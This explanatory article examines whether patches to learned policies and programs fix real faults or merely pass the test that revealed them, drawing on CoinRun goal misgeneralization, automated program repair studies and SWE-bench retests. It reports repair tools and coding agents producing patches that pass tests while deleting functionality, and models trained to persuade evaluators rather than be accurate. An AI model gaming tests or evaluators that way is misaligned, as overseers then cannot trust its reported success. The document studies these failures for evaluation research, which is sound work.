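# Whether hand edits to a learned policy fix the underlying error or only pass the test that revealed it

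## Patches, revealing tests and goal errors

A learned policy is a rule for choosing actions that a computer acquires through training rather than from a programmer. Learned policies control robots, play video games and, in language models, produce the next piece of text. Some turn out to pursue the wrong goal. Developers can then change a line of code, alter the numbers inside a neural network, or train the network further on examples chosen to correct the fault. A patch is any such change made to remove an observed fault.

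Suppose an agent fails a test, an engineer patches the agent, and it then passes. Passing the revealing test (the one that revealed the fault) shows that the agent behaves properly in that test, but it is poor evidence that the agent behaves properly elsewhere, because the engineer built the patch to pass that test. Programmers face the same problem. Gu, Barr and colleagues (2010), in *Has the Bug Really Been Fixed?*, found that fixes that failed to cure a bug, or created a new one, made up as much as 9% of all bugs in three software projects.

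A policy is anything that turns a situation into an action, such as a list of if-then rules, a decision tree, or a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Many policies come from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The designers write a reward, a formula that scores what happens. A training algorithm runs the policy repeatedly and adjusts it so that actions that led to high scores become more likely. The reward only scores what the agent does in the training situations, so if two different goals would earn the same score there, the reward does not favour the one the designers had in mind.

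### The agent that ran past the coin

The standard example is CoinRun, a simple video game that Cobbe and colleagues introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past stationary and moving obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle kills the character. The coin is the only source of reward, and a level ends when the character dies or takes the coin, or after 1,000 time steps.

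Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated levels, always with the coin against the wall at the right-hand end. In these levels, "take the coin" and "run to the right" earn the same reward. When the researchers then put the coin in random reachable places, the agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent rewarded correctly in training learns a different goal that earned the same reward there, and competently pursues it elsewhere. Moving the coin is a distribution shift, a difference between the situations an agent trained on and those it meets later.

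The word "competently" matters in the definition because an agent that froze or ran into the first monster would also miss the coin, but for lack of skill. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds the condition that the agent must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning roughly that a little tuning would bring out the right behaviour. If this condition is right, a small patch has a fair chance of working on goal misgeneralization, since the agent already has the skills it needs.

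The success rate alone would have hidden the fault, because it suggested that the agent half understood its task. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training in *CoinRun* and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. The agent took the coin in 59.13% of them, but a crude policy that only cycled at random between moving right, jumping right and dropping right took it in 55.50%. Most of the coins taken were just in the way. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in plain view behind the agent.

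Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible and found that the agent's score, averaged over ten training runs, hardly changed. However, Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than one that ignored it entirely would have, so the coin may have slightly influenced the agent's behavior.

Langosco and colleagues ran a further experiment to find out what the agent had learned instead. Its behaviour fitted both "run right" and "run to the wall", so they let the character pass through the end wall. It did so in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. Yet the critic, a second part of the network that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. The policy had learned to move right instead of seeking the coin, while the critic had learned to value the wall. An engineer who diagnosed the fault from the critic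 alone would have tried to correct an attraction to the wall that was not driving the agent's behaviour.

### When the reward itself is wrong

Goal misgeneralization is easy to confuse with a misspecified reward, a training reward that differs from what the designers wanted. If the designers of CoinRun had rewarded the agent for distance travelled to the right, an agent that ran past the coin would have learned exactly what it was rewarded for. According to Langosco and colleagues, unwanted behaviour scores well under a misspecified reward, while an agent with a misgeneralized goal scores poorly on its own training reward once the situation changes.

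The difference determines what can serve as a patch's test oracle, which is whatever decides the right outcome of a test. For the real CoinRun agent, the original reward can serve as the oracle, so a tester can move the coin somewhere new and check whether the agent collects it. With a misspecified reward, the same procedure would pass the faulty behaviour, and further training on that reward would strengthen it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with this kind of reward, in which feedback on language models' answers made the models better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, but no more accurate. Retesting those models with the same evaluators would not have exposed the problem.

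Real cases are not always easy to classify. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but which gave detailed advice on robbing a grocery store. They do not settle why. The model may have seen few harmful questions in training and learned to be informative whatever the request. But its raters were told to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded such advice directly.

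### Plausible, correct and overfitting patches

Let *S* be the set of all situations that matter, and *T* the much smaller set of situations in which someone tested the agent while making the patch. For each situation *s*, let *B*(*s*) be the set of acceptable behaviours. Call the policy π before the patch and π′ after it. Then:

- the patch is **plausible** if π′(*s*) is in *B*(*s*) for every *s* in *T*;
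- it is **correct** if π′(*s*) is in *B*(*s*) for every *s* in *S*, tested or not;
- it is **overfitting** if it is plausible but not correct, so that π′(*s*) falls outside *B*(*s*) for at least one untested *s* in *S*.

For CoinRun, *S* might contain every level the game can generate, with the coin in any reachable place. Even a good player sometimes dies, so in games that involve chance, "acceptable" has to mean succeeding at some stated rate.

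These terms come from research on programs that repair other programs. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, distinguished plausible patches from correct ones, and Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, borrowed "overfit" and "held-out" from machine learning. *ComPass* (2026), a paper on judging patches automatically, requires a correct patch to be equivalent in meaning to the fix the developer intended, which is stricter than the definition above. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, point out that two patches can return different outputs that are both permissible, which is why *B*(*s*) is a set and not a single answer.

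Yu, Martinez and colleagues (2018), in *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation*, divide a program's possible inputs into those it handled wrongly before the patch and those it handled correctly. An overfitting patch may fix the behaviour for only some of the first group (an incomplete fix), break it for some of the second (a regression), or do both. Regression tests check that behaviour which worked before still works, but not whether the patch fixed the behaviour that was wrong.

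Checking whether a fix is incomplete requires held-out tests. A test is held out only if neither its content nor its results influenced how the patch was written or chosen. An engineer who writes ten patches and keeps the one that does best on a certain test has used that test, even if nobody consulted it while writing the code. Wu and colleagues apply the same standard to language models. If a test's result led the model to revise its patch, that test no longer counts as unseen, though it can still serve as a regression test.

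### Two imagined patches for CoinRun

The following two patches are illustrations and have not been published. The revealing test is a level where the coin is on the far side of a crate. The unpatched agent clears the crate and the coin in one jump, runs to the right-hand wall and stays there.

One engineer adds a rule that sends the agent back to the left if it reaches the right-hand wall without finding a coin. Another changes the policy so that it steers by the coin's position from the start. Both patched agents take the coin in the revealing test, so both patches are plausible. The ordinary levels don't distinguish them either, because the coin sits against the wall and taking it ends the level. The turn-back rule never applies there, so that patch automatically passes every regression test of this kind.

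The two agents behave differently on a level where the coin sits on a ledge above the path near the start and the path later drops too far for the character to climb back. The agent with the turn-back rule runs under the ledge, drops, reaches the wall, turns back and gets stuck at the foot of the drop. The agent that steers by the coin takes it before going down. They also behave differently on a level with no wall at its right-hand end.

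| Imagined level | Unpatched agent | With the turn-back rule | Steering by the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin against the right-hand wall | takes it | takes it | takes it, if it still clears obstacles |
| Coin behind a crate (revealing test) | misses it | takes it | takes it |
| Coin on a ledge before a steep drop | misses it | misses it | takes it |
| Coin behind a crate, no wall at the end | misses it | misses it | takes it |

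The turn-back rule does not change the learned goal. The policy still runs right, and the rule compensates in one circumstance. Whether the rule is an overfitting patch depends on *S*. If every level the agent will meet has a solid end wall and a way back, and if nobody minds the detour, the patch is correct by the definition above. It stops being correct when someone adds levels with steep drops. So calling a patch correct means little until its maker states which situations it covers.

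Steering toward the coin is closer to what the designers wanted, but it can make the agent fail levels it used to finish. If the new steering overrides the old jumping, an agent with a coin straight ahead across a lava pit walks into the lava. A patch that fixes the cause can therefore do worse on regression tests than one that works around it, and an engineer who looked only at those tests would wrongly keep the workaround.

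### Kinds of edit, and who makes them

The simplest edit changes a line in a policy that people can read, as researchers have done with agents for Atari games such as Pong. A readable policy may also show its fault before any test does. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a policy in the form of a decision tree, trained on a grid where the goal always sat in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The tree showed on inspection that the agent had learned a solution for that one layout. New layouts confirmed it: the agent got stuck when the goal or the lava moved. (An agent that gets stuck may lack the skill as well as the goal, so on Shah and colleagues' definition this may not be goal misgeneralization at all.)

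An engineer can also add a rule and leave the rest of the policy unchanged, as with the turn-back patch. A neural network policy has no line of code to change, so the engineer has to alter weights directly, usually after experimenting to find which weights affect the fault.

The remaining kind of edit is retraining on data written for one failure. In CoinRun, this works surprisingly well. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure, and when Shah and colleagues spread the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level in training, the agent could handle coins anywhere. Retraining was less effective in a maze game where a mouse looks for cheese. Langosco and colleagues' agent kept heading for the top right corner until the cheese had appeared over quite a large region in training. Theory also gives a reason to expect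 trouble when corrective examples are few. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that training for the highest average reward can still produce goal misgeneralization if situations that separate the two goals are rare enough, because an agent with the wrong goal then loses very little reward on average.

Those CoinRun and maze agents had varied data from the start, but a patch is applied after an agent has learned the wrong goal. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied that order by training maze agents to reach an object of one shape and colour, then training most of them again on a second object. They tested each of the 108 agents on 276 pairs of objects. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for shapes and colours that played no part in the second goal. When the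 two goals shared a feature, the agents put much less value on whatever was new about the second. These are small networks in a toy setting, but the result suggests that retraining may add a new goal beside the old one rather than replace it.

Until recently people wrote nearly all patches, but by 2026 language models often write them. Wu and colleagues describe coding agents that receive a bug report and a body of code, write a fix and tests for it, and revise the fix after seeing the test results. A model that misreads the report can build the same misreading into both the patch and the test. A human author doesn't guarantee a correct patch either, since Smith and colleagues found that novice programmers also overfit to the tests they had.

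Language models can also help repair a game-playing agent. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, used the cheese maze. They paused training after two thirds of its 75 million steps and gave GPT-4 300 records of the agent's play. In 80% of queries, GPT-4's responses identified the agent's failure to distinguish the cheese from its usual location. Following GPT-4's suggestion, they ran the agent in mazes with the cheese placed at random and had GPT-4 compare pairs of runs. They built a new reward from its preferences and used it to finish training in the original mazes. They tried ten sizes of the region where the cheese appeared during training. In mazes with the cheese moved, the retrained agent did better than an ordinary one for seven of the sizes and about as well for the other three. The method brought no gain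 when the cheese had barely moved in training.

By the definition above, the mazes with randomly placed cheese were not a held-out test of the patched agent. The agent did not train on such mazes, and Nait El Barj and Sautory present its score there as generalization to unseen settings. But GPT-4 had already named this change in placement, and the new reward came from runs in mazes of the same kind. The individual mazes used for scoring may have been new, but they differed from the training mazes in the same way, so the score shows that the patch worked on the failure it was written for. A held-out test would have changed something else, such as the look of the cheese.

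## Software patches that pass every test and are still wrong

Software engineers have measured how often a patch passes its tests but is still wrong, both for patches generated by automatic repair tools and for fixes people wrote by hand.

### How automatic repair works

Many repair tools use a method called generate-and-validate, which means producing a large number of candidate patches and testing each one. The tool starts with a faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which fails. The failing test represents the bug, and the passing tests represent behaviour that the patch has to preserve. The search has three steps:

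1. The tool runs the tests and records which statements of the program each test executes. Statements that run only in the failing test are the main suspects.
2. It changes the suspect code. GenProg, one of the best-known tools, either deletes a statement or copies one in from elsewhere in the same program. The idea is that a programmer who got something wrong in one place probably got it right in another.
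3. It runs the tests on each changed program and stops when one passes them all.

GenProg keeps the candidate patches that pass more tests, then combines them and changes them again, imitating natural selection. RSRepair, also known as TrpAutoRepair, tries single edits at random, and AE tries them systematically. Qi and colleagues point out that test results give GenProg very little guidance for choosing among candidates. Most bugs in its benchmark come with only one failing test, so the unpatched program already passes all the others. A partly correct patch cannot score between that and a full pass, so the search can easily become random guessing.

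The tool never uses knowledge of what the program is for. Coding agents built on language models search far less blindly, but researchers have had to audit their fixes in much the same way.

### What the tools had really fixed

GenProg reportedly fixed 55 of 105 bugs in large C programs. AE reportedly fixed 54 on the same benchmark, and RSRepair reportedly fixed all 24 bugs it was tested on, each of which GenProg had supposedly fixed already. Qi and colleagues applied the published patches and reran the tests. They also built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality from a program.

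| Tool | Bugs attempted | Reported as fixed | Bugs with a plausible patch | Bugs with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | 105 | (new tool) | 27 | 3 |

Most of the reported fixes had never passed the tests. Some test scripts ignored the program's output and checked only its exit code, the number a program returns when it stops (0 normally means no error). This was true of 73 of the 78 test scripts for libtiff, a library for handling TIFF images. The script that ran the tests for the programming language PHP was written in PHP, and GenProg's set-up ran it on the patched version of PHP, so a patch could be accepted by breaking the test script. In their conference slides, Qi and colleagues show one accepted patch that makes PHP exit immediately with code 0.

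Most of the patches that did pass were also wrong. Of GenProg's 414 patches, 110 passed every test, and 5 of those were correct. Qi and colleagues had a test that exposed the fault in every wrong patch they analysed, so these verdicts don't depend on subjective judgments about the code. The main limitation is that they studied a single benchmark, although GenProg's own developers had assembled it.

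Of the 110 plausible GenProg patches, 104 amounted to removing a piece of the program or making it return early. These patches usually passed because the failing test was the only test of some feature, so removing the feature ended the failure without making any other test fail. One set of patches left the compression program gzip unable to decompress any file that wasn't empty.

A libtiff bug shows how this happens. Image files state their own dimensions, and multiplying large dimensions can produce a number too big for the space the program has set aside for it. The result wraps round to a much smaller number (an integer overflow), and the program may then reserve too little memory and write past the end of it. libtiff checked for this, but a coding error also triggered the check when there was no overflow. The test suite included a false alarm of this kind but no real overflow. The repair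 tools deleted the check, which stopped the false alarm and let every test pass. Deleting it also restored a security hole from an earlier version that let a remote attacker run their own code on the victim's machine.

A programmer who understood why the check was there would have corrected it, but the tests gave the same result whether the check was corrected or missing.

Kali, which only deletes functionality, did as well as the others. It removes a statement, forces a condition to be always true or always false, or makes a function return early. It found plausible patches for 27 bugs and correct ones for 3. In two of the three correct cases, the developers' own fix also just deleted an "if" statement. Qi and colleagues don't recommend using Kali to fix programs, but they found its wrong patches useful for diagnosis because these often pointed to the exact line that the developers later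 changed.

To check whether weak tests were to blame, Qi and colleagues repaired the test scripts, added the tests that had exposed the wrong patches, and reran GenProg on the bugs where it had failed. It produced 13 new patches for two of the bugs, all of them wrong. After they added two more tests, it produced no patches at all. One likely reason GenProg found no correct patches is that none were among the changes it can make. The changes that another tool, SPR, can make include correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, and GenProg can make only 3 of those patches.

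The pattern also holds in Java. In *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs*, Durieux, Martinez and colleagues (2015) tried three repair tools, GenProg, Kali and Nopol, on 224 bugs from real projects. They examined 42 plausible patches by hand and judged only 8 to be undoubtedly correct.

### Separate tests for repairing and for judging

Qi and colleagues wrote new tests after reading a patch, which is a good way to prove a patch wrong. To measure how wrong patches typically are, it is better to choose the tests before seeing the patches. Smith and colleagues did this with 998 faulty versions of six small C programs, which students had submitted in an introductory course. Each program had two independent sets of tests. The instructor wrote one set from the assignment description. The researchers generated the other by running KLEE, a tool that analyses a program and produces inputs to exercise all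 its branches, on the instructor's model solution.

GenProg and RSRepair used the instructor's tests to repair programs, and the KLEE tests were held out. Each tool found a patch that passed all the instructor's tests for more than half of the programs it tried. The median patch passed 75% of the held-out tests. If a program had already passed most of the instructor's tests, the patch was more likely to break held-out tests than to fix them. This matters for learned policies because editing an agent that behaves well except in one kind of situation could break much of the behaviour that already works.

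One assignment was to return the median of three numbers. A student's program failed when the third number was the median and the first was larger than the second, as in (2, 0, 1). The researchers had GenProg repair it using the six KLEE tests. Only one of those tests had a first number larger than the second, and its correct answer was the third number. GenProg changed the program to return the third number whenever the first was larger than the second, and the program then passed all six tests. But the patched program returns 8 as the median of 6, 2 and 8, and it fails two of the instructor's seven tests, while the student's version failed only one.

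GenProg also found a correct patch when run on the same tests with a different random seed. This patch returns the third number only after ruling out the other two, which works for any three numbers. Both patches had perfect scores, so GenProg could not rank the correct one higher.

When Smith and colleagues gave the tools only a quarter, half or three quarters of the instructor's tests, the patches did somewhat worse on the held-out tests. Where the tests came from mattered more. Patches that the tools built with the KLEE tests did much worse on the instructor's tests than patches built with the instructor's tests did on the KLEE tests. KLEE's tests exercise every branch of the code, but they don't necessarily cover the situations the assignment was about, as the median example shows.

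The students' own final versions also failed held-out tests, and the difference between students and tools was not statistically significant. The students overfit without ever seeing the instructor's tests. They could submit as often as they liked, and after each submission an automatic grader told them only how many tests they had passed.

Smith and colleagues also tried combining several patches for the same bug by taking a vote among their outputs. This gave little or no improvement because the patches tended to be wrong on the same inputs. Agreement among patches is therefore weak evidence that any of them is right.

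These were homework exercises, and the instructor's solutions were at most 24 lines long. Motwani, Soto and colleagues repeated the study in *Quality of Automated Program Repair on Real-World Defects*, using four tools on 357 bugs from five real Java projects. At least one tool found a patch for 106 of the bugs. For 71 of these, the researchers could generate thorough held-out tests from the developers' fixed version, with a median of 648 tests per bug.

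The share of patches that passed all the held-out tests was 13.8% for Par, 19.5% for RSRepair, 24.3% for GenProg and 46.1% for SimFix. The average patch passed about 96% of the held-out tests, while the unpatched programs passed 98.3% on average. When Motwani and colleagues took only each tool's best patch for each bug, 65% of these patches still failed to improve the program's score and 28.5% lowered it.

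Some of the failing patches may have been acceptable, because Motwani and colleagues generated their tests from the developers' fix. They acknowledge that this favours patches that behave like the developers' own. A patch can also pass 648 tests and still be wrong on an input that none of them contains.

The Java study's results only partly match the earlier study's on the value of more tests. Larger test sets were associated with better patches, and test sets that executed more of the code with worse ones, but both effects were extremely small. Smith and colleagues had used the number of tests as a stand-in for coverage, while Motwani and colleagues measured coverage directly. Adding more tests of the same kind seems an unreliable way to prevent overfitting.

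### Fixes by professional programmers

Even professional programmers write patches that pass the test and are still wrong. For *Where Is the Bug and How Is It Fixed?* (2017), Böhme, Soremekun and colleagues paid eleven professional software engineers and one researcher to fix 27 real bugs in two widely used programs, find and grep. For each bug, the participants received a short report, the code and a failing test. Of the patches they submitted, 97% passed that test, but the researchers judged only 63% correct after reviewing the code.

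One of the wrong patches is a clear case of human overfitting. In the find program, the option "-mtime -2" lists files less than two days old, and "-mtime +2" lists files older than that. The faulty version ignored the sign and listed files exactly two days old. A function moved the reading position past the sign, so the program missed the sign when it called the function again. The failing test used a minus sign, and the wrong patch restored the position only after a minus sign. The plus sign still failed, although the bug report described the fault with both signs.

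Böhme and colleagues report that participants gave essentially the same diagnosis of each bug. Many evidently diagnosed the bug correctly and still wrote an incorrect patch.

The conditions were hard, since participants had about 45 minutes per bug in 36,000 lines of unfamiliar code. Studies of fixes made during normal work have found lower rates of wrong fixes. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, Yin, Yuan and colleagues sampled fixes to Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a commercial operating system, all for bugs that had surfaced after release. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the fixes were wrong and affected users. Fixes for concurrency bugs, which depend on the exact timing of several things that happen at once, were wrong most often, at 39%.

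Developers' unfamiliarity with the code may be part of the cause. Yin and colleagues report that 27% of the wrong fixes came from developers who had never worked on the files involved. This figure alone is weak evidence, because such developers may also write a good share of the correct fixes.

The 9% that Gu and colleagues found is a share of all bugs, not of all fixes, so it can't be compared with these rates. They looked for bad fixes among bugs that developers had marked as fixed and later reopened, and read the comments to find out why. Bad fixes were the reason for 66%, 73% and 80% of the reopened bugs in the three projects. Their count leaves out bad fixes to bugs that nobody reopened, so the true number is higher.

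In their account, a programmer who has fixed a bug usually reruns the program on the input that triggered it, sees no error and moves on. They describe a bug in Rhino, a program that runs JavaScript code. Fixing it took three attempts over three months. The first fix left out one type of function call, and the programmer had written above it "no idea what to do if it's a TAIL_CALL". The second handled that case but broke other things and failed the regression tests, and the third worked.

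Engineers don't always try to write the correct patch. *The Design of Bug Fixes* (2013), a study based on 40 interviews and a survey of 326 engineers, found that how engineers fix a bug depends on many nontechnical factors, such as how soon the product is due for release. An engineer short of time may knowingly choose a patch that hides the symptom.

### How likely a passing patch is to be correct

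The difference between GenProg's record and a professional's follows from simple arithmetic. Let *p* be the share of candidate patches that are correct before anyone tests them, and let *f* be the probability that a wrong patch passes the tests anyway. Assume that correct patches always pass. The patches that pass are then all of the correct ones, *p*, plus the lucky wrong ones, (1 − *p*)*f*. So the probability that a passing patch is correct is

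*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose a tool searches blindly, one candidate patch in a hundred is correct (*p* = 0.01), and one wrong patch in ten passes the tests (*f* = 0.1). Out of 1,000 candidates, 10 are correct and pass. Of the 990 wrong ones, 99 also pass, so 10 of the 109 passing patches are correct, or about 9%. Now suppose an engineer diagnoses the fault before writing a patch, and half of the patches written this way are correct (*p* = 0.5). Out of 1,000, 500 correct patches and 50 wrong ones pass the same tests, so about 91% of the passing patches are correct.

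GenProg produced plausible patches for 18 bugs and correct ones for 2 of them, or 11%. A later tool, Prophet, learned from past human fixes which kinds of change tend to be right, and tried those first. On the same benchmark, according to slides by Qi and colleagues, it produced correct patches for 15 of 42 bugs, or 36%. (These figures count bugs, while the formula counts patches, so the comparison is loose.) Borrowing from human fixes doesn't always help, though. SimFix, the best of the four Java tools, builds on patterns from developers' patches, but so does Par, the worst.

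The main argument for hand edits is that someone who has worked out why a policy fails chooses from much better candidate fixes than a blind search does, so the same test result deserves more trust.

The argument depends on the diagnosis being right. If it is wrong, nearly all the patches that follow from it are wrong too, *p* is close to zero, and passing the tests hardly helps. The engineer can't tell when this has happened, because a wrong diagnosis can feel as convincing as a right one. An engineer who relied on the CoinRun agent's critic, for example, would have mistakenly tried to correct an attraction to the wall.

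A wrong diagnosis also affects *f*. An engineer works on a patch until the revealing test passes, and a mistaken theory that explains the failure will usually suggest some change that removes it. So *f* is close to 1 for the revealing test, and if it is exactly 1, the formula gives back *p* and the test has added no information. The experiment by Böhme and colleagues came close to this. If all the correct patches passed the failing test, so did about 92% of the wrong ones, and passing raised the chance that a patch was correct only from 63% to 65%. Most of the justified confidence in a hand edit therefore has to come from the evidence for the diagnosis, or from tests the engineer did not have while writing the patch.

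### How policies differ from programs

The formula applies to anything that people patch and then test, including policies, and the typical failures can occur there too. Developers could stop a language model from explaining how to rob a grocery store by making it refuse every question about shops. Like the libtiff patch, this would pass the test that revealed the error by removing something useful. If they then used the patched model to grade its own answers, they would repeat the mistake made with PHP, where the patched program ran its own tests.

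Policies are harder in other ways too. The first is that they have no written specification. Qi and colleagues stress that the correct behavior was clear for every bug they examined. Smith and colleagues had a model solution to compare with, and Motwani and colleagues had the developers' fix. A helpful answer to an arbitrary question has no model solution, so human judges have to serve as the test oracle, and *f* goes up when they accept a wrong answer.

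Gu and colleagues note that programmers, too, generally have no complete oracle, meaning a way to tell whether any given output is correct, so they rely on the project's tests and the behaviour of the old version. Qi and colleagues discuss ClearView, a system that patches programs while they run so that they survive attacks. In some cases nobody could say what the correct output would be, and ClearView's evaluators used simpler checks. A hostile team attacked ten security holes in Firefox, and ClearView's patches closed nine of them. The patched browser also correctly displayed 57 harmless web pages that the attackers had picked and the system had not seen before. A tester of policies can similarly check for particular things that must or must not happen, without defining the ideal behaviour.

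Programs and policies also differ in the role of chance. A program normally gives the same output every time it receives the same input, so a single run shows whether it passes. Many policies choose partly at random, or act in surroundings that vary. Armstrong and colleagues' CoinRun agent took the moved coin in 59% of levels without any patch, so a patch that does nothing would pass a test on one randomly drawn level with probability 0.59. If half of an engineer's patches are correct and always pass, and the other half do nothing, a pass on one level means only a 63% chance that the patch is correct. A correct patch can also fail through bad luck, which this calculation ignores. Testing on many levels reduces both errors, though the effort required depends on the design of the test. The poor record of fixes for concurrency bugs suggests that programmers also struggle when the same test can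 pass on one run and fail on the next.

The largest difference is probably that a policy's actions change the situations it meets next. In most software tests the input is fixed, and the patch affects only what the program does with it. There are exceptions. For two bugs, the tools that Qi and colleagues examined fixed a memory error by never releasing the memory, which works in a short test but can make the program run out of memory if it keeps running. With policies, such delayed effects are normal. The imagined turn-back rule for CoinRun sends the agent left through the level, so it approaches obstacles from the side on which it has had the least practice, and reaches them when the enemies are in different places. None of these situations came up when the unpatched agent played the level, so an engineer who tests the patch by replaying situations recorded from that agent will miss the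 ones the patch created.

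## What stronger tests found in coding agents' fixes

GenProg's record may be a poor guide to patches written with some understanding of the fault. Coding agents are a better comparison because many have attempted the same 500 software problems, and several research groups have retested the patches that passed.

### How SWE-bench Verified judges a fix

The 500 problems form a benchmark called SWE-bench Verified. Each starts from an issue, meaning a bug report or a request for a change, in one of 12 open-source Python projects. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the model receives the issue and the project's code, looks for the cause and edits the code. A set of tests, which the model does not see while it works, then runs on the result.

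According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, a patch must pass every test in two sets to count as a success. Tests in the first set fail on the original code and should pass once the issue is resolved. The second set contains regression tests, which already pass and must still pass after the patch.

The developers who originally resolved each issue submitted the tests along with their own code, which serves as the benchmark's reference patch. OpenAI had 93 professional developers screen tasks from the original, larger SWE-bench for unfair tests and vague descriptions, and kept 500. Even so, the original developers had written the tests to confirm one particular fix and had no reason to consider all the wrong fixes other people might write.

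SWE-bench Verified's tests are held out, provided they were not in the model's training data, so a patch that passes them has met a stricter standard than GenProg's patches did.

### Passing patches, tested again

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, retested 877 passing patches from three agents. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed when they resolved the issue, so Wang and colleagues began by running all the other existing test files in each project too. Of the 877 patches, 68 (7.8%) failed because they had broken behaviour that the project's own tests covered.

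Wang and colleagues then built PatchDiff, which prompts a language model with the agent's patch and the reference patch to write a test that passes with one and fails with the other. It found such a test for 260 of the 877 patches, and 215 of those patches had passed all the developers' tests.

One of these patches was for SymPy, a symbolic mathematics library that rejects points with imaginary coordinates. When a user switched off automatic evaluation, SymPy also rejected ordinary points such as (1, 2), because the function that extracts the imaginary part then returned a value that counted as "true" for any input. The developers changed the check to test whether the imaginary part is zero. The agent's patch skips the check whenever evaluation is off, so SymPy then accepts ordinary points but also accepts points with imaginary coordinates. This is the same mistake as deleting the overflow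 check in libtiff, although this agent had a written description of the problem.

A patch that behaves differently from the reference patch isn't necessarily wrong. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 right. They couldn't decide the other 51 because the issue didn't say what should happen where the two patches differed. In one undecided case, a user couldn't save a figure from the plotting library matplotlib to a file. Both patches fixed the bug, but the reloaded figure kept its link to the drawing surface with one patch and lost it with the other.

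If the 77 are typical of the 260, about 11% of all the passing patches are wrong, which would inflate the agents' scores by roughly six percentage points. The 11% counts every undecided patch as acceptable, and counting them all as wrong would raise it to about 31%. The true figure depends on requirements that nobody wrote down, and more testing would not narrow the range much. Experienced reviewers also disagree about patches. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which five developers judged each of 189 patches and all agreed on only 118.

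*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tried to strengthen the benchmark's tests directly by having GPT-4o write more of them, and found 26 tasks whose original tests were too weak. Of the 584 patches that had passed the original tests for those tasks, 92 were wrong. One task asked seaborn, another plotting library, to cope with missing data when fitting a curve. The original test had values missing from both the horizontal and the vertical data. An agent's patch handled this case but raised an error when only one of them had gaps.

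They also found that the benchmark misread test results in its text log when an entry ran over more than one line. As with GenProg and PHP, some patches recorded as passing had actually failed. Correcting the error revealed 79 of them.

In the largest retest, *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches (19.8%) from the 30 highest-scoring agents. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

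The UTBoost tests reject only 105 of the same 11,041 patches. So the share of patches that look wrong depends heavily on how hard the testers try. SWE-ABS creates its tests in stages:

1. GPT-5 writes new tests from the issue, the reference patch and the existing tests.
2. A program traces which lines of code the reference patch affects, and GPT-5 adds tests for any of these lines that no test executes.
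3. GPT-5 writes deliberately faulty versions of the reference patch that still pass the original tests. Whenever one of them also passes the new tests, GPT-5 writes a test to catch it.

The tests from the first stage rejected at least one passing patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. Covering the unexecuted lines in the second stage raised this only to 198, and inventing faulty patches in the third raised it to 251. The second stage probably added so little because a test can run a line of code without checking whether the result is right. Someone who has edited a policy can use the third stage's idea without special tools, by thinking of a wrong edit that would also have passed the revealing test and then looking for a situation where that edit would fail.

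One of the rejected patches concerned Django, a framework for building websites. Its administration pages have a "Save as new" button, which copies a record. Django showed the button to users with permission to change records, but copying creates a new record, so the button should require permission to add records. An agent's patch required both permissions. No original test had a user who could add records but not change them, so the patch passed.

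In another Django task, 25 patches did not convert a database password to text, so they fail if the password is a number. They passed the original test because its password was "secret", which is already text. As in Smith and colleagues' voting experiment, many patches were wrong in the same way.

Yu, Cao and colleagues classified 100 of the rejected patches by hand. Of these, 47 had wrong logic and 35 fixed only part of the problem. Simple slips, such as mishandling an empty input or counting one too many, were much rarer.

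Agents have clearly improved on the early repair tools. About four in five of their passing patches survived these tests, a far better record than GenProg's. The gain from weaker to stronger language models is smaller. In a comparison where every model worked only through a command line, Yu, Cao and colleagues list original scores of 23.2% for GPT-4o and 74.4% for Claude 4.5 Opus. The strengthened tests rejected about 28% of GPT-4o's passing patches and 22% of Claude's. Claude also solved harder problems, which may hide some of the improvement. These submissions date from 2025 or earlier, and the best agents of late 2026 may have a lower rejection rate.

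### Revising a patch until a visible test passes

The agents in these studies could not see the official tests, whereas an engineer who edits a policy usually can see the test that revealed the error. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) measured what happens when a model revises its patch against a visible test. For each of 449 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, one system wrote a patch and another wrote a test from the issue, both using the same language model. The benchmark's own tests stayed hidden.

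With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 50 of the 229 first patches that passed the generated test (21.8%) failed the hidden tests. With GPT-4o, 58 of 176 (33.0%) failed.

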